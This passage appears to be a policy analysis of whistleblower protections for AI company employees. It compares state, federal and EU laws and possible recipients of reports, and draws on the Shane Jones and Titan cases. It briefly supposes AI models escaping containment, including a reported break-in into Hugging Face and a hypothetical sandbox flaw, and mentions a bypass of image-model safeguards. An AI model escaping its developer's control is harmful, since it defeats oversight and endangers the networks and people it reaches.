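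The draft itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), seems to go further, because it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under a part of the federal employees' whistleblower law that contains the "substantial and specific danger" test. If a court let private employees use this cross-reference, the draft would protect their disclosures that meet the test. But that part of the law was written for government staff, and a company would surely argue that an AI engineer can't make a disclosure under it. Writing the danger test into the bill would remove that doubt.

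An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, other damages and legal fees. She would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if it didn't decide in time. Being able to go to court matters because the department can be very slow. Wilson and colleagues report that it took nearly four years to investigate the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower.

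For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, while leaving general laws in place. Section 1102.5 would survive because it applies to every employer, but SB 53's rules for developers probably would not. It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower chapter would survive, since it regulates employment but applies only to AI developers. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, presents the draft as raising the leading state protections to a national standard. That would be true for a recruiter in Texas, but a covered employee in California might lose the right to an anonymous process with monthly updates unless the final law included an equivalent.

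California staff would keep some protection, because the draft also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Breaking a framework would violate federal law, and section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's transparency and audit sections would expire after three years.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill they had developed as part of the same framework (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). It focuses on requirements for frontier developers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).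 Such a rule would also indirectly protect staff, because a breach-of-law threshold covers more concerns when the law requires more of companies. Progress has been slow, though, and none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The laws and proposals compared

| Law | Who has protection | What the report must concern | Who may receive it | Protection against |
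|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A breach of a statute or regulation | Managers, colleagues who can act, government agencies | Retaliation, and policies that prevent reporting |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | Managers, covered colleagues who can act, the state Attorney General, federal authorities | Retaliation, and policies or contracts that prevent reporting |
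| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Retaliation |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, volunteers, applicants, former staff | An actual or very likely breach of the AI Act | The employer and public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Retaliation, threats of it, and contracts that waive these rights |
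| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the SEC | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | Retaliation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence-bill amendment (proposed) | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The employer and government, including Congress | Retaliation and forced arbitration |
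| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal AI law, and arguably a substantial and specific danger | Managers, colleagues who can act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Retaliation |

### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the isolated computers on which her company tests how well its models can hack. She finds a flaw in the software that models use to download code, and realises that a capable model could exploit it to reach the internet. She tells her manager, who replies that the next test has to start on time. Two weeks later she sends the same warning to the California Attorney General. The company fires her before the test begins, when no model has escaped.

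Under section 1102.5, she has to point to a law that the company has broken. Running a risky test is not in itself illegal. If the company promised in its framework to keep such tests cut off from the internet, she can argue that it is breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. In that case section 1102.5 protects both of her reports. The company could reply that it had not broken any promise yet, because the test had not started. Her case would be stronger if earlier tests had used the same faulty software. If the company promised only "appropriate" precautions in its framework, she might have no case.

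SB 53's protection for reporting dangers avoids the timing problem because a danger exists before anyone gets hurt. She probably counts as a covered employee because her job is to keep models contained, and the statute's list includes models that escape their developer's control. But if she expected roughly what later happened at Hugging Face, a break-in at one company, she would struggle to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. She could argue that a model able to enter one well-protected network might next enter a hospital's. If she puts the chance of an escape at 10%, and the chance that an escape causes damage on that scale at 5%, the combined risk is 0.5%. The law requires a "material" risk but doesn't specify whether 0.5% is enough.

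If she worked in a New York office, she could rely on section 740 without estimating deaths or damage. She has already met its requirement to tell the employer first. She would still have to show a danger to public health or safety. A model that could disrupt a hospital clearly poses one, whereas a model that might copy another company's source code may threaten only property. She would also have to send her external report to a body the statute covers, but it covers many.

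In Dublin, she could report a breach that was very likely to occur, so it would matter less that the test hadn't started. The company would probably rely on the AI Act's exclusion for testing before release, and she would answer that she had reasonable grounds to think the Act applied. She could have gone directly to the authority without first raising the concern with her manager.

Dodd-Frank would not help her, because it protects reports to the SEC about securities law violations, and she told a manager and a state official about a technical danger. Even if the company had misled investors about its containment, she would have needed to report that to the SEC before the company dismissed her.

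The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fit her case best, if Congress passed it. It would let her report a substantial and specific danger to national security as well as to public safety, and a model that can break into computers fits that description. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would protect such an employee. The Great American AI Act would protect her if she could show that the company had broken its framework, or if a court accepted the Act's reference to the federal employees' law.

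### Broad and narrow thresholds

Companies have some good reasons to prefer a narrow threshold. A broad one increases the risk of leaked secrets and mistaken reports. It also makes it easier for an employee who expects to lose her job to claim protection, because almost any strong model poses some danger.

The word "specific" excludes many weak claims. An engineer who believes that the whole industry is moving too fast may be right, but she has not identified a specific danger, as she would by naming the faulty download software and explaining how a model could use it. A danger threshold would therefore leave many of the broadest objections to AI development unprotected. This should reassure companies, although their lawyers seem less reassured.

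A narrow threshold also gives less certainty than figures like "more than 50 people" and "$1 billion" seem to offer, because nobody can forecast the damage from an escape that has never happened. The engineer in San Francisco knows the flaw well but has almost no idea how much harm it would cause. Asking whether a danger is substantial and specific is also vague, but the answer at least depends on something she knows about.

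Most of the risk to trade secrets depends on who receives the report. LawAI suggests that if companies fear for their secrets, the law could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. Bullock and Arnold recommended such an office to California's advisers for the same reason. A mistaken report to that office would take up some officials' time, while a correct one might prevent an accident. This tradeoff would be less favorable if the office received thousands of vague warnings and missed the important ones.

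The best argument for narrow thresholds is that they make a bill easier to pass. LawAI thinks SB 53's drafters wanted above all to avoid controversy, after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 is now law, while Grassley's broader bill had still not reached a vote when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. A narrow law protects engineers better than a broader bill that hasn't passed, but this justifies a narrow threshold only as a start. California could now widen it by adopting the wording that New York and Illinois already apply to every employer.

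A law that combined a danger threshold with confidential recipients would cover the engineer's warning without exposing the flaw to attackers. The law should also cover contractors, because outside testers may find the same flaw. However, none of the American laws and proposals in the table lists an outside evaluator such as METR as a recipient, so the engineer could lose her protection by sending an evaluator the same evidence she had sent to the Attorney General.

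## Regulators, auditors, legislators and the press

An employee who takes a concern outside her company needs to find someone who can act on it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 whistleblowers from a range of industries between 1978 and 2020. Half made their first report to an outsider, and at least 83% made their last report to one. The sample came from lists of famous cases, which probably exaggerates these figures, but an earlier study of whistleblowers found the same shift toward reporting to outsiders.

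It helps to judge outside recipients by whether they can understand the concern, keep the employee's name and the company's secrets confidential, compel the company to act, and do so before the release or the accident, though none does well on all four.

| Recipient | Understands the concern | Keeps it confidential | Can compel the company | Acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Probably | Yes, and accepts anonymous reports | Yes, over breaches of the AI Act | Unclear |
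| California Attorney General | With technical help | Mostly | Can sue for fines | Unlikely before a launch |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Mainly the financial side | Yes, by law | Yes, over securities violations | Rarely |
| Legislators | Depends on their staff | No general duty | Only through a committee's subpoena | Rarely |
| Journalists | Varies | The source's name, but not the story | No | Often within days |
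| Advice groups | Often | Yes | No | Yes, but only with advice |
| Outside auditors | Yes | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Yes, if they already work with the company |

### The EU AI Office and California

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It opened a reporting tool at the end of November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of AI developers can use it. They may write in any official EU language and attach documents.

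The tool also handles anonymity well. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which the office can ask questions and the employee can answer without giving a name. This helps because a first report often leaves out something an investigator needs. According to the Commission, the office's separate complaints tool, which anyone can use, requires a name and contact details. An insider who uses that form by mistake loses her anonymity.

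Even the right reporting form can't keep an employee anonymous if few people know what she reported. If only four people know that a test ended early, for example, the company can question all four.

For the tool's first eight months, users had no legal protection under the AI Act. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that the Commission acknowledged this gap. Users gained that protection on 2 August 2026, when the Commission also gained its main powers over developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

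The office has technical staff and can consult a panel of independent scientists, so it is probably the regulator best able to understand a report about a frontier model. How quickly it would act is harder to judge, because the Commission promises updates through the inbox but gives no deadline for a decision. An evaluator whose company plans to launch in a week needs an answer within days.

In California, covered employees can report dangers to the state Attorney General, and AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy links to the Attorney General's whistleblowing page. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to that office.

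SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a rival can't obtain them through a records request. But the Attorney General's office consists mainly of lawyers, and the Office of Emergency Services is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Either would need technical help to decide whether a flaw in download software could let a model escape. The Attorney General can sue for fines, but SB 53 doesn't give either office the power to block a model's release. A warning might still delay a launch if it led an official to call the company, since few executives would want to release a model days after the Attorney General had asked about it.

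### The SEC and the sorting problem

The SEC runs the best-known whistleblower programme in the United States. When someone's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) counts about 24,980 tips and 47 people who received awards, or roughly one recipient for every 530 tips. More than 14,000 of those tips came from two people, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) pointed out that this made the apparent record number of tips doubtful. Without those two people's tips, the total was below 11,000, slightly lower than the comparable figure for the year before.

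The ratio of awards to tips also understates how many tips are useful. Awards usually come years after the tip, and a tip can help an investigator without leading to a penalty of more than $1 million. The commodities regulator, which runs a similar programme, reported that about 42% of its enforcement matters involve whistleblowers (Law360, *A Look At SEC, CFTC's Record Year For Whistleblower Awards*, 2024). Tips are therefore valuable if investigators can identify the useful ones.

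The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's 27,000 tips to the same two people. The agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275 applicants. It can ban people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five that year, but this doesn't solve the problem of people who send thousands of tips.

An AI office would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports a year, ten of which describe a serious hidden danger. Its reviewers recognise nine of the ten, but also wrongly mark 5% of the other 990 as serious. They then have about 59 reports to investigate, of which only nine are serious. If another 1,000 worthless reports arrive, they will have more than 100 to investigate, and still only nine serious ones. A report of an urgent danger could easily be left waiting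 behind the false alarms.

Beri and Baker recommend giving an AI whistleblower office enough staff to avoid this. They cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 employees to sort tens of thousands of tips. That figure may be misleading. The SEC's Office of the Whistleblower, which has about 30 people including contractors, mostly assesses claims for awards and does not sort tips. A different office, staffed by lawyers, accountants and market specialists, reads them. Their broader point still holds, because an AI office would need reviewers who can read test logs, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do.

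The SEC does best on confidentiality. With some exceptions, the law forbids it to reveal anything that could reasonably identify a whistleblower, and the SEC removes even the case name and the percentage paid from its published award decisions. Its powers are strong but cover only breaches of securities law, and fraud specialists would handle an engineer's report about a model's hacking ability. The public record shows no action on the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts, so even a complaint within the SEC's remit may bring no visible result for years.

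#### Whether to pay for warnings

Cash rewards are the SEC programme's most distinctive feature, and Beri and Baker want an AI office to offer them too. Their argument relies partly on Wallmeier's 2023 review of whistleblowing experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. These experiments can isolate the effect of money, but participants usually risk only a small sum in a short session, far less than an employee whose career is at stake.

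Beri and Baker's own cases provide less evidence about rewards. Money was among the motives of eight of the 30 whistleblowers, but only four had used a legal process that could have paid them. At least 26 seemed to have a moral motive.

Paying for reports could crowd out moral motives. Someone who would have reported a danger because it was the right thing to do may be less willing once the report looks like a way to get rich. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe an experiment in which Israeli students collected donations for charity. Students paid the equivalent of 1% of what they raised collected less than unpaid students. Those paid 10% collected more than those paid 1%, but no more than unpaid students.

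Wallmeier's review found conflicting evidence on whether rewards crowd out moral motives for whistleblowing. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the costs, which seems reasonable for fraud. Their conclusion is less clear for AI safety, where many potential whistleblowers took their jobs for moral reasons and companies might accuse a paid whistleblower of inventing a danger. If crowding out occurs, a small reward could be the worst choice, because it would cast doubt on the whistleblower's motives without making up for a lost career.

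Rewards may also bring in more false reports. Beri and Baker answer that false reports matter little as long as the office doesn't punish innocent companies because of them. They underestimate the work of sorting reports, since reviewers spend time even on the ones they reject.

The SEC's model would also pay little for the most important warnings. If an engineer reports a flaw and the company fixes it before the test, there is no fine and she receives nothing. Even when a company breaks the rules, California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. A 30% share of that would be $300,000, far less than the $1.7 million or more that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. The SEC's threshold would rule out even that award for a single violation, because it requires penalties of more than $1 million.

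An award set as a percentage of the fine also gives an employee some reason to wait until the violation, and the likely fine, has grown. The SEC discourages this by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. An AI office could avoid the problem by paying a fixed sum for a warning that proves correct, whether or not anyone pays a fine. It could instead cover lost wages and legal costs, which would reduce what an employee loses by speaking up without making it look profitable.

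### Legislators and journalists

A legislator can ask a company embarrassing questions and try to change the law if it doesn't cover the danger. But an individual member of Congress can't order a company to do anything. A committee can issue a subpoena, though normally only with the support of its chair or a majority of its members. Congressional offices have no general duty to keep an employee's report secret, and few have staff who could assess a report about a frontier model.

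Journalists can't compel a company either, but they can act within days. OpenAI began to back down over its exit papers the day after Vox published its first report. Journalists also have strong reasons to protect their sources. California law helps them do so, but no federal statute gives them the same protection.

Journalists' promises of confidentiality have limits. In Beri and Baker's sample, all four people who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it. One of them, Reality Winner, was identified soon after she leaked a document to the news site The Intercept. Journalists also can't publish a warning while keeping its substance confidential. The press is therefore better suited to concerns about an unfair contract, or a broken promise that is easy to understand, than to concerns about a technical flaw that attackers could use.

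#### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tried most of these recipients within about three months. In his spare time he had been testing DALL·E 3, an OpenAI model that generates images and on which Microsoft based its own tool, Copilot Designer. In early December 2023 he reported a way around some of its safeguards. His letters, collected in Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, and his statement to GeekWire allow a fairly exact chronology:

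| Date | Whom he told | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | His managers, then Microsoft's security reporting system | The security team closed the case the same day and referred him to OpenAI |
| 9 December | OpenAI, through its website | He had received no reply five days later |
| 14 December | OpenAI's board, in a public letter on LinkedIn | Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it, and he did |
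| 30 January 2024 | Two US senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general | He met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee in February |
| 6 March | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a committee of Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter |

The security team turned Jones away, saying that it watched for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts and that the problem he reported didn't seem to affect either. Jones also wrote that the company's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded to five people and issued no tracking numbers. According to him, a senior leader for Copilot Designer said the office didn't pass on reports about the product.

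Microsoft and OpenAI disputed his finding, telling GeekWire that they had each investigated and that his technique did not get past their safety filters. Microsoft also said that one of its senior product leaders had passed his report to OpenAI, and that the company had recommended he use its internal channels so it could test his concerns before he made them public.

The companies may have been right about the technique, but Jones made a different complaint in his letter to the FTC. He wrote that Copilot Designer sometimes produced sexualised images of women when a user typed only "car accident". This could happen even if the filters worked as designed. OpenAI had described a similar tendency in an early version of DALL·E 3 when it released the model. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool or, failing that, to warn users and stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone.

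The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's complaint but declined to comment further (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). The agency normally keeps its investigations secret, so its silence doesn't prove that it did nothing. But neither Jones nor parents whose children used the app could know whether anyone was working on the complaint.

The press got a quicker result. CNBC reported on the letters on 6 March, and by 8 March Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts involved, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool also refused to show children with assault rifles, though it still produced violent car crashes and images of Disney characters. The letter to the FTC came on the same day as the news report, so it is impossible to be sure which had more effect. Microsoft said it constantly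 adjusts its filters, but the changes closely matched the examples in the press, which suggests that publicity was better at getting those examples fixed than the underlying problem.

Jones's case was unusually easy to make because anyone could check his claim by typing two words, and he had few secrets to protect. An employee with a complicated warning about an unreleased model would find it harder to interest a senator or a reporter, and could do more damage by sharing it with them.

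### David Lochridge and the Titan submersible

David Lochridge did take his concerns to a government agency with a formal procedure, but the procedure failed for different reasons. He was director of marine operations at OceanGate, a Washington State company that planned to take paying passengers to the Titanic wreck. According to the US Coast Guard (2025), he inspected the company's new submersible, later called Titan, and on 18 January 2018 reported 26 items that needed correction or further attention. At a two-hour meeting the next day he argued for more hull tests, and OceanGate dismissed him within days.

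OceanGate later said in a lawsuit that Lochridge was not an engineer and had refused to accept its lead engineer's assurances that listening for sounds in the hull would detect problems better than the scan Lochridge wanted. He had also said he would not authorise any dive with people aboard until the company did the scan. The company accused him of provoking his own dismissal soon after it helped him get permanent residence in the United States.

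On 6 February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency. He sent it his inspection report and warned that the manufacturer had certified the viewing window only to 1,000 metres, while OceanGate planned to take passengers to 4,000. OSHA told him the case was urgent because it involved public safety, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*.

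According to OSHA emails, an investigator interviewed Lochridge that week and then went on leave. On 23 February the investigator asked Lochridge whether he counted as a "seaman", because the most relevant law protected only seamen from retaliation. Lochridge replied within half an hour. On 26 February the investigator emailed the Coast Guard to say that OSHA was investigating, and in March he told Lochridge that the Coast Guard knew of the complaint.

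The Coast Guard did not know. After the accident, its forensic examiners found that OSHA's email had never reached the intended officer, who no longer had that duty anyway. OSHA apparently did not follow up when it got no reply. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself, perhaps because he thought OSHA already had.

OSHA had also written to OceanGate, as it does in retaliation cases. In March the company asked Lochridge to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 towards its legal costs, the BBC reports. On 25 June it sued him and his wife, accusing him, among other things, of giving OSHA confidential information. The investigator later said the lawsuit had been "a big red flag", but he had a large backlog and never began to investigate.

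About eight months after the complaint, a caseworker told Lochridge that 11 other cases were ahead of his, according to his testimony in Webjosh's *Titan implosion could have been prevented, says OceanGate ex-director*. He withdrew the complaint on 13 December, citing the emotional toll and the lack of progress. OSHA approved a settlement on condition that the agreement did not stop him from giving truthful information to government investigators. In June 2023 the Titan imploded on its way to the Titanic, killing all five people on board.

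Lochridge told a Coast Guard hearing in September 2024 that the disaster might not have happened if OSHA had investigated, Euronews (2024) reported. Coast Guard investigators partly agreed, concluding that proper follow-up might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its Titanic trips, according to The Maritime Executive. This is plausible but uncertain, because Lochridge had inspected the first hull, which OceanGate later replaced with the one that failed. The company also planned to register the vessel in the Bahamas and use it only outside US waters, which would have made any order harder to enforce.

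OSHA also couldn't use Lochridge's retaliation case to ban a dive. It could have investigated whether OceanGate had punished him unlawfully and ordered the company to compensate him, but the Coast Guard had authority over vessels. Meanwhile, more than 20 submersible experts signed a letter urging OceanGate's chief executive to follow industry safety practices. They understood the danger well and wrote while the company was still testing, but they had no power to make it comply.

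What happened to Lochridge could easily happen to an employee of an AI company. If the company fires her for warning about a model, a retaliation claim may get her job back years later, but the official who handles the claim may have no power over the model. She should therefore send the technical warning separately to an agency that has that power, and ask the right person there to confirm that it arrived. An agency that forwards a warning should also ask the right person at the receiving agency to confirm that it arrived.

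### Groups that only advise

An experienced adviser might have told Lochridge to write to the Coast Guard himself. Several nonprofits now offer this kind of help to AI staff. AIWI puts staff in touch with pro bono lawyers and specialist organisations, and offers grants towards their legal defence. A conversation with one's own lawyer is normally privileged, so it is one of the safest ways to discuss a concern outside the company.

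AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for employees who aren't sure whether a danger is real. The employee asks a question anonymously, without revealing confidential information, and she and AIWI choose independent experts to answer it. An engineer could ask whether 150 failed attempts are enough to rule out a hacking ability, but not whether a particular filter is safe if she would have to describe its secret design. The service is therefore more useful for general technical questions than for flaws that depend on a company's own methods.

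Official programmes tend not to give whistleblowers legal advice. The SEC's staff returned more than 3,000 calls to its hotline in fiscal 2024, usually within three business days, but they don't advise callers on the law. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office should have its own advice body, partly because whistleblowers are often under severe stress. They cite a study in which half of 26 whistleblowers from the pharmaceutical industry reported stress-related health problems.

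Advice can also reduce the sorting problem, because people who have spoken to an expert are less likely to send a regulator a mistaken or unreadable report. But an advice group has no power over the company, so if it tells an engineer that her fear is justified, she still has to find someone who can act on it.

### Outside auditors

An outside auditor could overcome several of these weaknesses. It works with the company's permission, so it may already have seen the model, the test results and the safeguards. An employee who shows it a test log might reveal only what the company has agreed to share. Because the auditor is already at work, it doesn't need months to open a case.

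Companies have promised such outsiders access. In September 2026, Sam Altman offered evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors may have to apply, are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

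An auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that pays it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved Enron accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress made independent directors of public companies responsible for hiring the auditor and for receiving employees' anonymous complaints about accounting.

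Financial auditors also have a duty to report illegal acts, first to the company's board and then, if necessary, to the regulator. Under a 1995 law, an auditor that finds a serious illegal act that executives have not dealt with must, in certain cases, report this to the board. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC, even if it also resigns. An AI safety auditor with a similar duty could report an employee's concern to a regulator so that the employee wouldn't have to do so herself. Such a duty would require a regulator able to receive the report and a clear definition of what to report, since the most dangerous decisions about a model may be legal.

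#### Whether staff may speak freely

Altman's promise about what evaluators may see doesn't settle what employees may tell them. An auditor could see every document and still never meet an engineer without a manager in the room. The documents will not include tests the company decided not to run or doubts nobody wrote down.

OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers, whatever the reason for it, makes this a practical concern. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Even if that doesn't happen, a careful employee who doesn't know the rules will probably answer auditors' direct questions but volunteer nothing.

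A company could specify in the auditor's contract what employees may tell the auditor, and explain those terms to its staff. The contract could let employees discuss anything within the scope of the audit, including matters the auditor hasn't asked about, while keeping model weights and personal data off limits. The auditor could promise not to tell the company who said what. This promise would be easier to keep if the auditor routinely interviewed everyone on a testing team. If the auditor speaks privately to all 20 evaluators before each release, the company learns little from knowing that any one of them was interviewed.

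Such interviews would suit the evaluator whose manager stopped her test after 150 of 400 attempts. She could mention it in an ordinary conversation, and the auditor could check the log that afternoon. The auditor would understand the problem, keep her name out of its report and still have several days before the launch. The auditor's powers would determine whether the company had to finish the test. If the auditor could report only to the executives who had approved the launch date, her concern would go back to the people most likely to reject it. Those executives would have a much stronger reason to run the remaining 250 attempts if the auditor could also write to independent directors and then to a regulator.

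## Whether internal and external channels strengthen each other

Internal and external channels can be *complements*, meaning each makes the other work better. For example, executives might finish a test because an employee could otherwise write to a regulator. The channels could also be *substitutes*, if employees take concerns to outsiders instead of managers and managers respond by telling employees less.

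### The case for having both

Managers know more than outsiders and can usually act sooner. A manager who hears on Tuesday that a test stopped after 150 of 400 attempts could restart it on Wednesday, while a regulator would still be learning what the test was for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied the same idea in its 1996 policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns*. The agency said it normally expects workers to raise safety concerns with the company that runs the plant, which usually has the detailed knowledge and resources to deal with a problem promptly.

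Staff may bypass their managers anyway, and some laws encourage it. After *Digital Realty*, an employee who wants Dodd-Frank's protection has to go to the SEC. The NRC took a middle position, letting workers come to it at any time but expecting that they will normally have told their employer beforehand or at the same time. It deleted a firmer draft sentence about the duty to inform employers after commenters suggested that it might deter people who feared retaliation. It also warned companies that it would look closely at any punishment of a worker for going to the regulator without telling them. This approach seems about right, because a strict rule would do the most harm to people with the worst managers.

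Fast internal reporting helps only if the manager wants to act. OpenAI executives reportedly received an early warning about poor monitoring but answered that the tests had to move fast. Supporters of outside recourse argue that managers listen more carefully when employees can take a concern outside the company. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) provides some evidence for this, using whistleblower cases obtained from the US government. After companies faced allegations, they misreported their finances less than comparable companies did, and the difference lasted at least two years. But somebody had already reported these companies, so the result is weaker evidence about companies that only fear a report.

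Managers might also react by telling staff less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can then repair it or report it. When rewards for reporting are moderate, the manager tells the worker, who usually repairs the defect. When rewards are very large, the worker is more likely to report the defect, so the manager keeps quiet and it may remain.

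The result comes from theory rather than data, and it concerns financial rewards. An employee at an AI company who has legal protection but no prospect of a reward has less reason to report a defect that she could simply repair. The danger is still real, because an AI company could restrict access to its test results in the name of security, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was being careful or hiding something.

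An internal record also makes an outside report more credible. A regulator who receives a dated warning and the company's reply can see what managers knew, and when. David Lochridge was able to send the workplace-safety agency the same inspection report he had given OceanGate. The record is also useful when it counts against the employee, because if the head of safety answered her with good reasons, the regulator can read them.

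However, managers who expect outsiders to read their replies may stop writing them. In California, SB 53's quarterly reports to directors limit this problem. An employee who raises a concern internally and soon afterward contacts a regulator may also lose her anonymity, because the first complaint makes it easy to guess who made the second, unless she used an anonymous line internally or several colleagues raised the same concern.

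### A company's choice in numbers

Suppose an engineer tells a company that its model has a dangerous flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost the company $10 million. Leaving it would cost an expected $4 million from accidents and lawsuits. The public might lose far more, but the company wouldn't pay for those losses. If the story got out, the company would lose another $50 million from fines, lost customers and delays.

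Let *p* be the chance of exposure if the company does nothing. Leaving the flaw then costs 4 + 50*p*, and the company saves money by fixing it when

4 + 50*p* > 10, or *p* > 12%.

With no outside channel, *p* is close to zero and the company politely refuses the engineer's request. If *p* is 20%, the company fixes the flaw, because leaving it would cost 14. She may never contact anyone outside, so an outside channel can be useful even if hardly anybody uses it.

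This works only if fixing the flaw makes exposure less likely or less costly. Suppose instead that employees report 30% of flaws to outsiders whatever the company does, and that each report costs it 50. Fixing the flaw then costs 10 + 15 = 25 and leaving it costs 4 + 15 = 19, so the company no longer has a reason to fix it. In practice, the news will hurt a company less if it has already fixed the flaw, but the example still shows why employees should give managers a chance to fix a flaw first, when it is safe, and why regulators should treat a prompt repair leniently.

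The company may also be able to hide the flaw. Suppose the chance of exposure is 30%, and the company can spend 2 to cut it to 5% by keeping the matter out of writing and away from most staff.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the flaw | 10 | 10 |
| Leave it and keep normal records | 4 + 30% of 50 | 19 |
| Leave it and hide it | 2 + 4 + 5% of 50 | 8.5 |

Hiding the flaw is now the cheapest choice. Raising the penalty for exposure helps a little, but the company would still hide the flaw unless exposure cost more than 80. It may be easier to make hiding more expensive. If hiding cost more than 3.5 instead of 2, for instance because regulators fined companies for missing test logs, fixing the flaw would be cheapest again. An outside channel therefore needs to be paired with record-keeping rules.

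These numbers are all invented, and real executives don't know *p*. They may also care about safety for its own sake, or care so much about a launch date that they ignore a 30% risk. The calculation is most useful for showing what an outside channel has to change.

### When most reports are wrong

So far we have assumed that the engineer is right. Suppose instead that only one report in five describes a real flaw, and that the company can't tell which. If it responds to every report with a fix costing 10, it spends 50 for each real flaw it removes. That is well worth spending if the flaw could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not if the flaw sometimes produces a rude picture.

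False alarms also weaken the threat of exposure. If ignoring a false report costs the company nothing, ignoring a report of unknown quality costs on average one fifth of 4 + 50*p*. That exceeds 10 only when *p* is above 92%, compared with 12% when every report is true. A company that has to choose between fixing everything and fixing nothing will therefore usually fix nothing.

The company does better to investigate. If a reliable check costs 2, each real flaw requires five checks and one repair, for a total of 20, less than half as much as before. The company prefers investigating to ignoring reports once *p* exceeds 32%. This is probably the best argument for a well-staffed internal channel, because the people who built a model can often check a claim about it more cheaply than a regulator can.

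A substantiation rate of one report in five is realistic, at least in nuclear power. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, the agency substantiated an average of about 22% of the concerns it received about reactors over five years. For other users of nuclear materials, such as fuel plants and hospitals, the figure was 47%. These concerns include complaints about retaliation as well as reports of technical faults. An unsubstantiated concern isn't necessarily false, because the evidence may have been too thin to decide.

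Mistaken reports can cost companies money too. Kuang, Lee and Qin (2021), in *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that companies facing allegations to regulators had higher audit fees, whether or not the allegations were correct. Auditors were more likely to criticise a company's internal controls only when an allegation proved correct. They could apparently tell correct allegations from mistaken ones, but the companies had to pay for that work.

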